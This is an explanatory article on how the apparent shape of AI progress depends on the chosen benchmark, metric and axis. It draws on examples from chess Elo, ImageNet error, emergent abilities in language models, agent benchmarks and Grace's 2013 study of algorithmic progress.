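# How AI Progress Varies by Task, Metric and Distance to the Goal, and Whether It Is Typically Linear

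## What it means to say that AI progress is linear

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) measure progress by testing programs on set tasks, such as labelling photographs, translating sentences or playing chess. A forecaster can draw a line through several years of results and continue it past the last one. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes this method, trend extrapolation, as the most common statistical forecasting technique. It gives the example of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the Elo ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards in the first edition of their AI textbook, published in 1995. (Elo ratings score players so that a given difference in rating always implies the same expected result.) Russell and Norvig continued the line and predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in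 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat him in a match that year.

Few AI forecasts have been as accurate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because chess had a widely accepted measure of performance on which humans already had scores, while most forecasters tried to predict something like "machine intelligence", which has no such measure. A forecaster with several years of results therefore has to choose which trend to extend and how far. Both choices are difficult because the same results can form a straight line, a steepening curve or a flattening curve, depending on what the forecaster plots.

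### Benchmarks, metrics and records

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems. The metric is the quantity they plot as performance, such as accuracy, error rate or Elo rating. Many graphs of AI progress show only the best-so-far record, which consists of the results that beat every earlier result on the benchmark.

PASCAL VOC, a contest in which programs had to find objects such as cars and dogs in photographs, makes a convenient small example. The metric is mean average precision, on which a perfect detector scores 100. Eckersley and Nasser (2017), in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, list published results on the 2010 edition for two tracks. On one track entrants could train their programs only on the contest's own pictures; on the other they could use outside pictures as well. These are the best results of each year, with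 a dash where the list has none:

| Year | Contest pictures only | Outside pictures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 36.8 | – |
| 2011 | 34.1 | – |
| 2012 | – | 33.1 |
| 2013 | 39.7 | 40.4 |
| 2014 | 40.4 | 53.7 |

With contest pictures only, the record consists of 36.8, 39.7 and 40.4. The 2011 score of 34.1 is excluded because an earlier program had scored higher. A record can never fall, even if typical systems get worse, and a flat stretch may mean that the problem was hard or merely that nobody published. A record also requires a test that stays the same. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversation programs, has to change its questions every year, so Eckersley and Nasser call its metric unstable.

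With contest pictures only, the record rose 3.6 points in four years, and a straight line at that pace reaches 100 around 2080. With outside pictures, it rose 20.6 points in two years, and the line reaches 100 in 2018. Three results are far too few to support either date, but the test photographs and the metric were the same, and the gap of about sixty years comes from a difference in what the programs could learn from. For cases like this, Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, recommends speaking of "states of the art" in the plural and stating the hardware, the data and the amount of human tuning behind each one.

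### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of these trends often run together three claims:

- Rates of progress differ between tasks.
- Progress within a task is usually a straight line.
- A straight line can be extended until it meets the goal.

Few people would dispute that AI progresses faster on some tasks than on others, but the claim is hard to state exactly because tasks are measured in different units. Chess programs gain Elo points, factoring programs gain digits and image classifiers gain percentage points, and there is no direct way to compare a gain of fifty in one unit with a gain of five in another. A comparison needs a common measure, such as the number of years each task took to go from one agreed level to another. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a panel of experts what research on AI forecasting should address, and the resulting list included the question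 "Why is progress faster in some metrics than others?" The nine experts who rated the question gave it 3.4 out of 5 for importance, below the average of 3.83 for all the questions.

Progress on a task is linear if it brings equal gains on a stated metric in equal periods of time, whether those gains are large or small. The claim has no meaning until someone names the metric. Saying that progress is usually linear also requires a fair sample of tasks, and the tasks with long records are the ones that somebody found both worth measuring and easy to measure. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) warns that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones, particularly where developers use the measurements to guide their work. Her example is that speech recognition is easier to measure in specific circumstances than across the breadth of circumstances in which it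 works. She expects progress on well-defined metrics to overstate the progress that people care about. She also trusts competitions more than retrospective studies, for which researchers may have picked a problem because it had gone well.

Even a perfectly straight twenty-year record would not by itself justify extending the line to the goal. Whatever produced the past gains has to continue, and the goal has to have a position on the same axis. Chess met the second condition because Kasparov had a rating. Human-level performance in general has no agreed axis, so a forecaster can fit a line closely to past progress and still be unable to predict when AI will reach that level. It is consistent to accept that most records are straight but deny that any will stay straight as far as the goal. It is also consistent to believe that rates of progress differ enormously and doubt that progress is typically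 linear.

### The choice of axes

When a quantity doubles every year, each year's rise is twice the last, so its graph is an exponential curve. The graph of its logarithm is a straight line because every doubling adds the same amount to the logarithm.

The choice of axis matters when a forecaster extends the line. Imagine that a score is 10, 20 and 40 in three successive years, and the goal is 320. If the forecaster extends a straight line on a logarithmic axis, the score keeps doubling every year and reaches the goal in three more years. If they extend a straight line through the last two results on an ordinary axis, the score rises by 20 a year and takes fourteen years to reach the goal.

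Chess is the standard example of writers agreeing on the facts about progress but disagreeing about its shape. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, so their odds against any fixed opponent have improved exponentially. Ord objects to papers that contrast "only" linear progress in chess with progress in other fields, because the difference may come entirely from the units. He does not think either description of chess is clearly better.

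Whether progress looks linear also depends on the horizontal axis. It usually shows time, but it can also show compute (the amount of calculation that goes into building or running a system) or research effort. In Grace's example, doubling the speed of a chess program makes the number of levels it searches grow logarithmically, the number of positions it examines grow exponentially, and its Elo rating grow linearly. These descriptions use two different horizontal axes. Search depth grows logarithmically with speed, while the number of positions grows exponentially and the rating linearly with the number of doublings. Search depth would also grow linearly with the number of doublings.

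Suppose a score gains the same amount with every doubling of compute, and compute doubles every year. The score is a straight line when plotted against time, but it flattens when plotted against compute, because each equal gain takes twice as much additional compute as the last. A forecaster who extends the line in time is also assuming that compute will keep doubling every year. If the doubling time stretches to two years, the slope halves, even though each doubling still adds the same amount to the score.

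Progress is not always plotted against inputs, mostly because nobody knows the inputs well. Grace mainly collected data on outputs, noting that even when a chess program belongs to one person, it is unclear how many hours that person spends on it or how many of the ideas came from elsewhere. Brundage suggests counting research years adjusted for quality, or using funding as a rough substitute, as researchers studying energy technology have done.

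### Ranking scales and interval scales

Taking a logarithm is one of infinitely many ways to renumber a scale, and how many of them are legitimate depends on the kind of scale. The usual terms come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who sorted scales in the 1940s by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies his types to AI. A leaderboard is an ordinal scale. It ranks systems without showing how much better one is than another, so any renumbering that keeps the order is as good as the original. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, one unit is the same amount everywhere, and the only permitted changes are to shift the zero and to stretch or shrink the unit.

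Suppose three systems are released a year apart, each better than the one before. If we number them 1, 2 and 3, progress is steady. If we number them 1, 4 and 9, it accelerates, and if we number them 1, 10 and 11, it nearly stops. All three numberings preserve the ranking, so on a scale that only ranks systems, whether progress is linear depends on the numbers we choose. On an interval scale, linearity is the same under every permitted rescaling. If a score *y* follows the line *y* = *mt* + *c* over time *t*, then any permitted rescaling *ay* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero, follows *amt* + (*ac* + *b*), which is also a straight line, though its slope and starting point may differ.

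Benchmark accuracy is both a raw score and a count of correct answers. The table of Stevens's examples in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists raw scores among the ordinal scales and counts among the ratio scales, which have equal units and a true zero. Treated as a count, accuracy supports a clear claim that a system answers fifty more questions correctly each year. It is less clear what that claim implies about ability. On a 1,000-question benchmark, moving from 30% to 35% adds fifty correct answers, as does moving from 90% to 95%, but the two gains may not require the same improvement in ability.

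Statisticians have a method for getting from counts to something closer to an interval scale. Item response theory estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks, on the assumption that a model's score rises roughly linearly with its capability except where the benchmark is much too easy or much too hard for it. The formula is

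score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the capability of the model, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, α sets how steeply the score climbs, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Once one has settled on this curve, the data allow *C* only to be shifted or stretched, along with *D* and α, and so it behaves as an interval scale.

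But whether progress looks linear depends on the choice of curve. If σ is the standard logistic curve and we replace *C* with *C*′ = e^*C* and *D* with *D*′ = e^*D*, the formula becomes 1/(1 + (*D*′/*C*′)^α), which predicts exactly the same scores for every model on every benchmark. Yet a series of models that improves linearly on *C* improves exponentially on *C*′, and no benchmark result could show which of the two is the real capability.

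*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes the resulting dispute. Some researchers defend the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), or their logarithm, as a proper basis for measurement, because a statement such as "this student's odds are twice that student's" is meaningful. Others reply that the fitted scale is merely convenient, since any order-preserving change to the abilities gives an equally valid model. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) raises the same objection and proposes measuring in bits, a unit with a true zero. The objection seems mathematically right, but steady gains in log-odds still have a definite meaning, which is that the odds multiply by the same factor each year. They cannot establish that ability itself grew by equal steps.

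Not all statisticians accept Stevens's categories as rules. Velleman and Wilkinson argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who use his terms today have not answered the criticisms made when he introduced them. A forecaster can draw a line before this dispute is settled, as long as they say which unit the line is straight in and why that unit is of interest. One advantage of time as a unit is that an hour is the same length on any benchmark. This is part of the appeal of the time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled human working time) at which a system succeeds with a given probability.

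It is also hard to measure AI as a whole with a single number. Perrier observes that one system may beat another at some tasks and lose to it at others, in which case there may be no single ranking to put numbers on. Ord adds that even if everyone agreed on a ranking, it would not show how far apart the systems are.

### Where the claims come from

Systematic attempts to collect the evidence are fairly recent. Grace wrote her report as a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. She wanted to know how fast algorithms improve, whether they do so smoothly or in jumps, whether early gains give way to diminishing returns, and how much progress comes from large insights rather than later tinkering. She hoped that the history of ordinary algorithms would indicate how fast an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own successors, might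 proceed. MIRI's announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, defined algorithmic progress as better performance for a fixed amount of computing hardware. The six domains were solvers for logical satisfiability problems, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, the factoring of large numbers, mixed integer programming (a branch of optimisation), and some forms of machine learning. Grace described the result as a collection of "first glances". Many of her records reflect both better programs and faster machines, so she had to estimate how much of the improvement came from the machines and subtract it.

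Brundage wanted a model of AI progress rather than a data set. He argued that existing methods for evaluating AI were static. They could be used to grade a system at a given moment, but they had no variable for time or effort, which principled extrapolation requires. He also argued that researchers developed benchmarks one at a time, to spur work on each, without examining how they relate to one another. He asked for metrics that register degrees of progress, unlike the Turing test, which a program either passes or fails. His main application was unemployment, where the order in which tasks become easy to automate may matter more than the date of "human-level" AI. He also noted that, in technology forecasting generally, short-range forecasts had done better than long-range ones, and quantitative forecasts better than qualitative ones.

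In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation, tried to collect the scattered measurements in one online notebook. EFF wanted to know how much was hype and how much was real progress, and which kinds of AI it should begin to engage with on legal, political and safety grounds. Eckersley and Nasser started the collection and organised it by problem, listing the metrics for each problem and the dated measurements for each metric. They added Grace's data, measurements by Jack Clark and Brundage, and Sarah Constantin's 2017 survey of performance trends, which covered how much deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had improved performance on different tasks. They invited other researchers to add results, but the updates stopped at the end of 2017, and the notebook remains online as an archive.

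## How the choice of metric changes the shape of the trend

### ImageNet error on three axes

The ImageNet challenge was an annual contest, first held in 2010, for programs that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each test photograph had one correct label even if it showed several things, such as a strawberry and an apple, so the organisers let a program name up to five categories and marked it right if one matched the label. Top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the guesses matches the label. The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), gives the winner's top-5 error for each year up to 2014. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, adds 2015 and 2017 but not 2016.

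| Year | Accuracy (%) | Error (%) | −ln(error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 71.8 | 28.2 | 1.27 |
| 2011 | 74.2 | 25.8 | 1.35 |
| 2012 | 83.6 | 16.4 | 1.81 |
| 2013 | 88.3 | 11.7 | 2.15 |
| 2014 | 93.3 | 6.7 | 2.70 |
| 2015 | 96.43 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 2017 | 97.75 | 2.25 | 3.79 |

The last column is the negative natural logarithm of the error (as a fraction), so it rises as programs improve.

Accuracy rose by 9.4 points in 2012, when a deep neural network won for the first time. It rose by 4.7, 5.0 and 3.1 points in the next three years, and by only 1.3 points in total over the two years after that. Measured by accuracy, progress slowed after 2012. In the last column, however, the yearly gains from 2011 to 2015 were 0.45, 0.34, 0.56 and 0.63. Equal gains in this column mean that the error shrinks by equal proportions, and over those four years the winners removed on average about two-fifths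 of the remaining errors each year.

The line is only roughly straight. The step from 2010 to 2011 was just 0.09, when the organisers were still changing some of the categories. After 2015 the pace fell to about 0.23 a year, less than half the earlier pace. Changing the metric therefore removes the apparent slowdown between 2012 and 2015, but some of the slowdown after 2015 remains.

Constantin made this change of metric after publishing her 2017 survey. She had written that gains in image recognition seemed to be flattening out as programs approached human accuracy (a trained person makes about 5% errors on ImageNet). After others objected, she added a correction saying she had been wrong. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so gains measured in percentage points have to shrink near the top however fast the programs are improving. When she used the logarithm of the error instead, she found roughly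 linear progress on ImageNet from 2010 to 2016, with a jump in 2012. She then collected results on six image-recognition benchmarks and plotted them the same way. All rose over time, some in clearly straight lines, with the possible exception of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

The MNIST figures in her survey show why she hesitated. The best error was 0.7 to 0.8% in 1998, 0.4% about five years later, 0.39% after ten years, 0.23% after fifteen and 0.21% after twenty. Starting from 0.7%, the logarithm of the error falls by 0.56, 0.03, 0.53 and 0.09 in successive five-year periods, which looks more like two bursts than a line. But the MNIST test set has only 10,000 digits, so the last improvement amounts to two digits. For a program that makes 21 mistakes, correcting one changes the logarithm by 0.05. A logarithmic axis stretches the region where the fewest mistakes remain, so chance and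 mislabelled examples have more influence on the shape of the curve there.

The logarithm of the error also corrects the scale only near 100% accuracy, not near 0%. A program that improves from 1% to 2% accuracy has doubled its successes, but its −ln(error) rises only from 0.01 to 0.02. Its log-odds rise by 0.70, because log-odds treat both ends of the scale alike. The two metrics almost coincide above 90% accuracy, so the choice between them matters mainly for benchmarks on which AI systems start near zero.

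In the early contests, the ImageNet organisers also computed two other error measures. Top-1 error allows one guess. Hierarchical error penalises a program less for confusing two breeds of dog than for confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only the simplest. A ranking is enough for a contest, but measures that agree on the ranking can still give trends with different shapes, as the columns of the table show.

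### Elo ratings and win rates

Since Elo ratings are already logarithmic, steady gains look quite different once we convert them into win rates. If players A and B have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, the expected score of A is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Suppose that a chess program gains 200 points in every period. The table shows its expected score against two opponents whose ratings never change. One starts level with it, and the other starts 800 points ahead.

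| Points gained | Against the equal opponent | Against the stronger opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 200 | 76% | 3% |
| 400 | 91% | 9% |
| 600 | 97% | 24% |
| 800 | 99% | 50% |

The program's rating rises linearly throughout. Its win rate against the equal opponent appears to level off, with gains of 26, 15, 6 and 2 percentage points, while its win rate against the stronger opponent appears to accelerate. In both columns, its odds of winning multiply by about 3.2 every period.

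Every 400 points on the Elo scale multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that an Elo rating does not require two players, since we can count each correct answer as a win against the benchmark. By this measure, the ImageNet winners gained about 390 Elo points on the test between 2011 and 2015.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Some tests give credit only if every part of an answer is right. If a task has *L* steps, and a system has the same independent chance *p* of getting each step right, it completes the task with probability *p*^*L*. Here is what happens on a 20-step task when *p* rises evenly:

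| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.92 | 19% |
| 0.94 | 29% |
| 0.96 | 44% |
| 0.98 | 67% |

The success rate on each step rises by two percentage points at a time, while the gains on the whole task grow from 7 points to 23. The effect is more extreme with 200 steps, where success on the whole task is still under 0.1% when *p* is 0.96 and only 2% when *p* is 0.98. A researcher who saw only the final scores would report years of failure followed by a breakthrough. One who knew the number of steps and trusted the assumption that they are independent could recover the steady improvement in each step by taking the twentieth root of the scores in the table.

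### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic is central to an argument about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. They plotted performance against model scale rather than date, but a forecaster who plots successive, larger models against time faces the same problem.

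In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that the model's loss per token, a measure of how badly it predicts the right one, falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows, following a power law (*N*/*c*)^α with *c* positive and α negative. The chance of getting one token right is then

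*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α),

which also changes smoothly. If the scoring rule demands *L* correct tokens, accuracy is about *p*^*L* and can shoot up. If the researcher instead counts the additions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the answer, a metric called token edit distance, the result is about *L*(1 − *p*), which falls in proportion to the error per token.

Small test sets make the jump look even sharper. A model that gets each of five digits right 30% of the time gets all five right about 0.24% of the time. On a test of 100 questions, it will usually score zero and appear unable to do the task at all.

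Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they measured accuracy, performance on the longer answers rose abruptly with model size. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was more accurate than chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *p*^*L* implies.

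"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" uses published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, because its researchers could not query some companies' models. At most five of the 39 metrics used in BIG-Bench showed signs of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that another researcher had compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple choice grade. Exact string match requires the whole answer to be right. Multiple choice grade gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and no credit otherwise, so a model can improve steadily without gaining a point.

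The 92% is weaker evidence than it looks, because if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics, most of the jumps would appear under them even if the metrics didn't cause them. Schaeffer and colleagues reply in part that BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and that the other metrics showed no jumps. Their check on Google's LaMDA models is more convincing because it holds the outputs fixed. LaMDA had seemed to acquire some abilities suddenly under multiple choice grade, but the jumps disappeared when they rescored the same outputs with the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the truth.

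Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. One family of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the skill abruptly. Another family classified handwritten characters, and it showed the same pattern when the networks earned a point only for getting a whole series of characters right.

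These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that every jump arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that language models may well have emergent abilities, and write that some reported ones "appear to be mirages". Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. For example, when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the results can fall into two separate clusters, with some runs acquiring an ability and others not. An average over many runs would then rise gradually, hiding the abrupt changes in individual models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

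People also disagree about which metric matters. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number is worthless, so it would be odd to score it 90%. For someone who wants to know when a system becomes useful for such work, exact match may be the right metric and the jump is real. Schaeffer and colleagues partly concede this when they say the best metric arguably depends on human preferences. But their result is still useful for forecasting, because if the chance of getting each digit right has been rising smoothly, a forecaster can extend that curve and then calculate when whole answers will start to come out right. Someone who looks only at exact match has no trend to extend until the jump has begun.

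### One model, two scores

The benchmark *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, reports both kinds of metric. It consists of 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts and emails, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. The first version of OSWorld scored tasks as pass or fail. Its developers decided that this was too coarse for long tasks, because an agent that did nothing would get the same score as one that did almost everything but missed the final check. The new version divides each task into an average of 27 checkpoints and awards partial credit.

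*RSIAgent* (2026) defines both metrics using a score from 0 to 1 for each task. The partial score is the average over all tasks, and the binary score is the share of tasks that score exactly 1. The best configuration that the developers tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum thinking, had a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. Both scores describe the same attempts, so the gap between them cannot be progress. Together they imply that Opus earned an average of about 43% of the credit on the tasks it failed to finish.

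These results also show that real tasks can depart far from the *p*^*L* model. If Opus had an independent 54.8% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would complete roughly one task in ten million, but it completed one in five. Its successes must cluster, so that it passes nearly every checkpoint in some tasks and fails many in others. The model's qualitative prediction holds up better, as *OSWorld 2.0* reports that completion falls towards zero on the longest tasks while partial scores stay high.

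The two metrics can even disagree about which system is ahead, which never happened on ImageNet. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 21.2% completion and 53.3% partial credit for its largest model, which puts it ahead of Opus 4.8 on completion but behind on partial credit. The difference in completion is less than one task out of 108, and different teams ran the tests, so the order is weak evidence of which model is better. Comparing the 20.6% completion for Opus with the 53.3% partial credit for the Qwen model would be much more misleading, because it would suggest an enormous lead where there is almost none. *RSIAgent* uses only 82 of the 108 tasks, so its averages are not directly comparable with scores on the full set.

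In a second case, the metric stays the same but the test set-up changes. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and manages the model's memory. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

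The 37-point gap is again a difference at one moment. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. There was already evidence that the set-up mattered. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect of retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations, with no change to the model.

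Whether the new model or the new harness made more difference again depends on the metric. In percentage points, going from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness adds 55, and switching Astra to the Provider Adapter adds 37. In log-odds, if we treat the scores as success rates, the new model adds 3.0 and the new harness adds 6.4. The log-odds comparison is not very reliable, because it depends so much on the last fraction of a percentage point. If Astra had scored 99.5% instead of 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, the harness would have added 4.8 instead of 6.4.

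### Ranking systems without sizing the gaps

Lizka Vaintrob objects to most graphs of benchmark scores over time because of what she calls the "Y-axis problem". A typical benchmark score is the fraction of a varied set of tasks that a system completes, so it depends on how many tasks the designer included at each level of difficulty. If many tasks are of similar difficulty, a small improvement will let a model complete all of them and the score will rise sharply, whereas a large improvement will barely change the score if it covers a range of difficulty with few tasks. The bends in the curve may therefore reflect the designer's choices more than any change in the pace of AI progress.

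Vaintrob's example is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, 300 of them in its original three tiers. A model that solves half of them is not halfway to automating mathematics. If its score suddenly rises by 20 points, a new training method may have made it much better at mathematics, or it may have picked up one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems. The score is the same in both cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to look at the problems. She concludes that people should use such scores to rank models loosely and notice milestones, but not to extrapolate trends. She doubts that averaging many benchmarks would fix this, because they resemble one another and 20 of them might provide only as much information as three.

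Lewis generalizes the argument by separating two steps, one from the measurement to the thing it measures, and another from that thing to what we really want to know about. Claims about order can hold even when both connections are only approximate. For example, someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4. But it would be absurd to say that the first person is 50% better, because claims about size need both connections to be almost exact. Lewis applies this objection to the Epoch Capabilities Index and time horizons as well as to raw scores.

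Using natural units answers only part of the objection. Vaintrob herself is less worried about Elo ratings, Brier scores, profits and time horizons, because these units come with the activity or describe something in the world. Speed is similar, since a runner who covers 100 metres in half the time really is twice as fast. But Lewis points out that running speed is a poor measure of how good someone is at football, so good units solve the problem with the first step but not the second. Even Elo, which measures winning chances well, may not measure everything we mean by skill. The best chess programs now never lose to people, so judged by their odds of winning, they would be millions of times better than any human player. Much of this advantage comes from never making a clear mistake, and Lewis doubts that avoiding mistakes should count for nearly everything.

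The same result can also have several natural units. If a company pays a clerk to correct each wrongly labelled photograph, the natural unit is the number of errors. Measured that way, ImageNet progress slowed sharply, from 94 fewer errors per thousand photographs in 2012 to only 13 fewer over the two years to 2017. If a company cannot use the program until it makes fewer than one error in a million, the natural unit is the logarithm of the error rate, because equal proportional cuts are equal steps towards the goal. Constantin's original observation was correct for the first company, but she mistakenly treated it as a fact about how fast image recognition was improving in general.

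In another reply, a reader of Vaintrob's essay suggested that trends straightened by a simple change to the vertical axis tend to stay straight. ImageNet allows a small test. A least-squares line through the accuracies from 2010 to 2015 predicts an impossible 108% for 2017. The same procedure on −ln(error) predicts an error of 1.8%, and the winner's error was 2.25%. This second prediction was somewhat too optimistic but close enough to be useful, even if equal steps on that axis don't represent equal gains in ability.

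This is a single benchmark, and its curve was already straight on a logarithmic axis. The reply also depends heavily on the word "simple". Any record that only rises can be made perfectly straight by moving the tick marks one at a time, but such an axis would be useless for prediction because the position of the next mark isn't fixed before the next result arrives, as it is on a logarithmic axis.

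Some comparisons don't depend on the choice of axis. If one group of models reaches a given score nine months after another, the delay is nine months whatever scale we use for the scores. Vaintrob considers measuring such lags a powerful use of benchmarks. A forecast such as the 1.8% can also be tested without choosing an axis, because it gives an error rate for a particular year and the 2017 contest could prove it wrong.

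## Algorithms and game programs before deep learning

Before deep learning became common, researchers had decades of results for chess programs, factoring methods and several other kinds of software. Grace collected many of them in a 2013 report. The table lists her findings by domain, with chess and Go on separate lines.

| Domain | Metric | Rate | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | Time to solve a problem | 5–15% better a year | Very uneven between problems |
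| Chess | Elo rating | 50 points a year | Straight until 2007 |
| Go | Rank, in stones | 1 stone a year | Roughly straight, with bumps |
| Factoring | Digits in the largest number factored | 5.5 digits a year | Roughly straight |
| Physics simulation | Effective calculations per second | Varies by application | Exponential |
| Mixed integer programming | Speed on fixed hardware | Doubles every year | Exponential, uneven between versions |
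| Machine learning | Percentage accuracy | Shrinking gains | Flattening |

Most of the records that improved steadily did so in proportional terms. Elo ratings are logarithmic, and so is a count of digits. Adding 5.5 digits a year means that the largest number factored grows about 300,000-fold every year. Machine learning is the domain where researchers usually reported raw percentages and where progress seemed to be flattening.

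### Grace's records in detail

A SAT solver looks for a way to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Solvers compete on the same problems in a regular contest, and Grace compared the best times from 2007, 2009 and 2011. She found 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive contests and that at least one solver had solved. On average, the best time fell by 35% over two years, or 19% a year. (Her summary gives the lower range of 5 to 15%, although most of the averages in her tables are higher.)

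Few individual problems followed the average. When Grace divided each problem's later time by its earlier time, the ratios were spread almost evenly between zero and one, and a few problems took two to ten times longer than before. The slowest problems improved most. Those that had taken over 100 seconds needed 24% less time each year, compared with 9% for those that had taken under a second.

Go programs are rated in stones, the number of extra pieces a weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. They improved by about one stone a year for three decades, but the gains were uneven. In the Ing Challenge, which offered prizes to programs that could beat strong young players with a handicap, the winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change over a separate three-year stretch. Some of the unevenness came from the contest's rules, which allowed progress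 to be measured only in steps of two stones.

The factoring record rose from around 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits. These records had no time limit, and the computing time behind each one grew about 10,000-fold after 1990, so Grace could not say how much of the rise came from better methods. She would have preferred to know how many digits a program could factor in a fixed time, but the records don't include this.

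Her evidence on physics simulation comes from a report that argued for funding such simulations, so she assumes its examples were chosen to look impressive. In simulations of magnetic fusion, better software increased speed about as much as better hardware did. For one kind of model of magnetic materials, better hardware made simulations a thousand times faster between 1970 and 1995, and better theory and algorithms made them a further ten million times faster.

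Mixed integer programming means finding the best plan when some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send. One test took versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver, released between 1991 and 2007 and ran them on 1,852 practical problems. Speed doubled each year, and the test seems to have used the same hardware throughout, so the gain came from the software alone. Progress was less regular in linear programming, a related field, where algorithms became about 3,300 times faster in the years before 2004 and then barely improved until 2011.

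For machine learning, Grace relied partly on experts' impressions. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, said that in language processing an almost trivial method often does fairly well, a moderate amount of work then brings a notable improvement, and even very large efforts after that add little. For example, a program that simply links each pronoun to the most recent noun it could refer to is right 75 to 80% of the time. Roger K. Moore, who had studied speech transcription, thought that error rates for conversational speech were levelling off at 20 to 50%.

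Percentages exaggerate this kind of slowdown, but sometimes progress also slows when the error rate is plotted on a logarithmic axis. In parsing, where a program works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, the best reported accuracy rose from 77% in 1989 to 90% in 1992 and 93.2% in 2008. The error rate more than halved in the first three years, then fell by only a third over the next sixteen. These figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference in pace is large.

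### How smooth was progress overall?

Grace concluded that gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from better hardware, so algorithms supplied between a third and a half of the total. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), a page from a research project to which Grace also contributed, repeats this estimate with "low confidence". The magnetic materials are a clear exception, where algorithms contributed more than twice as many factors of ten as hardware.

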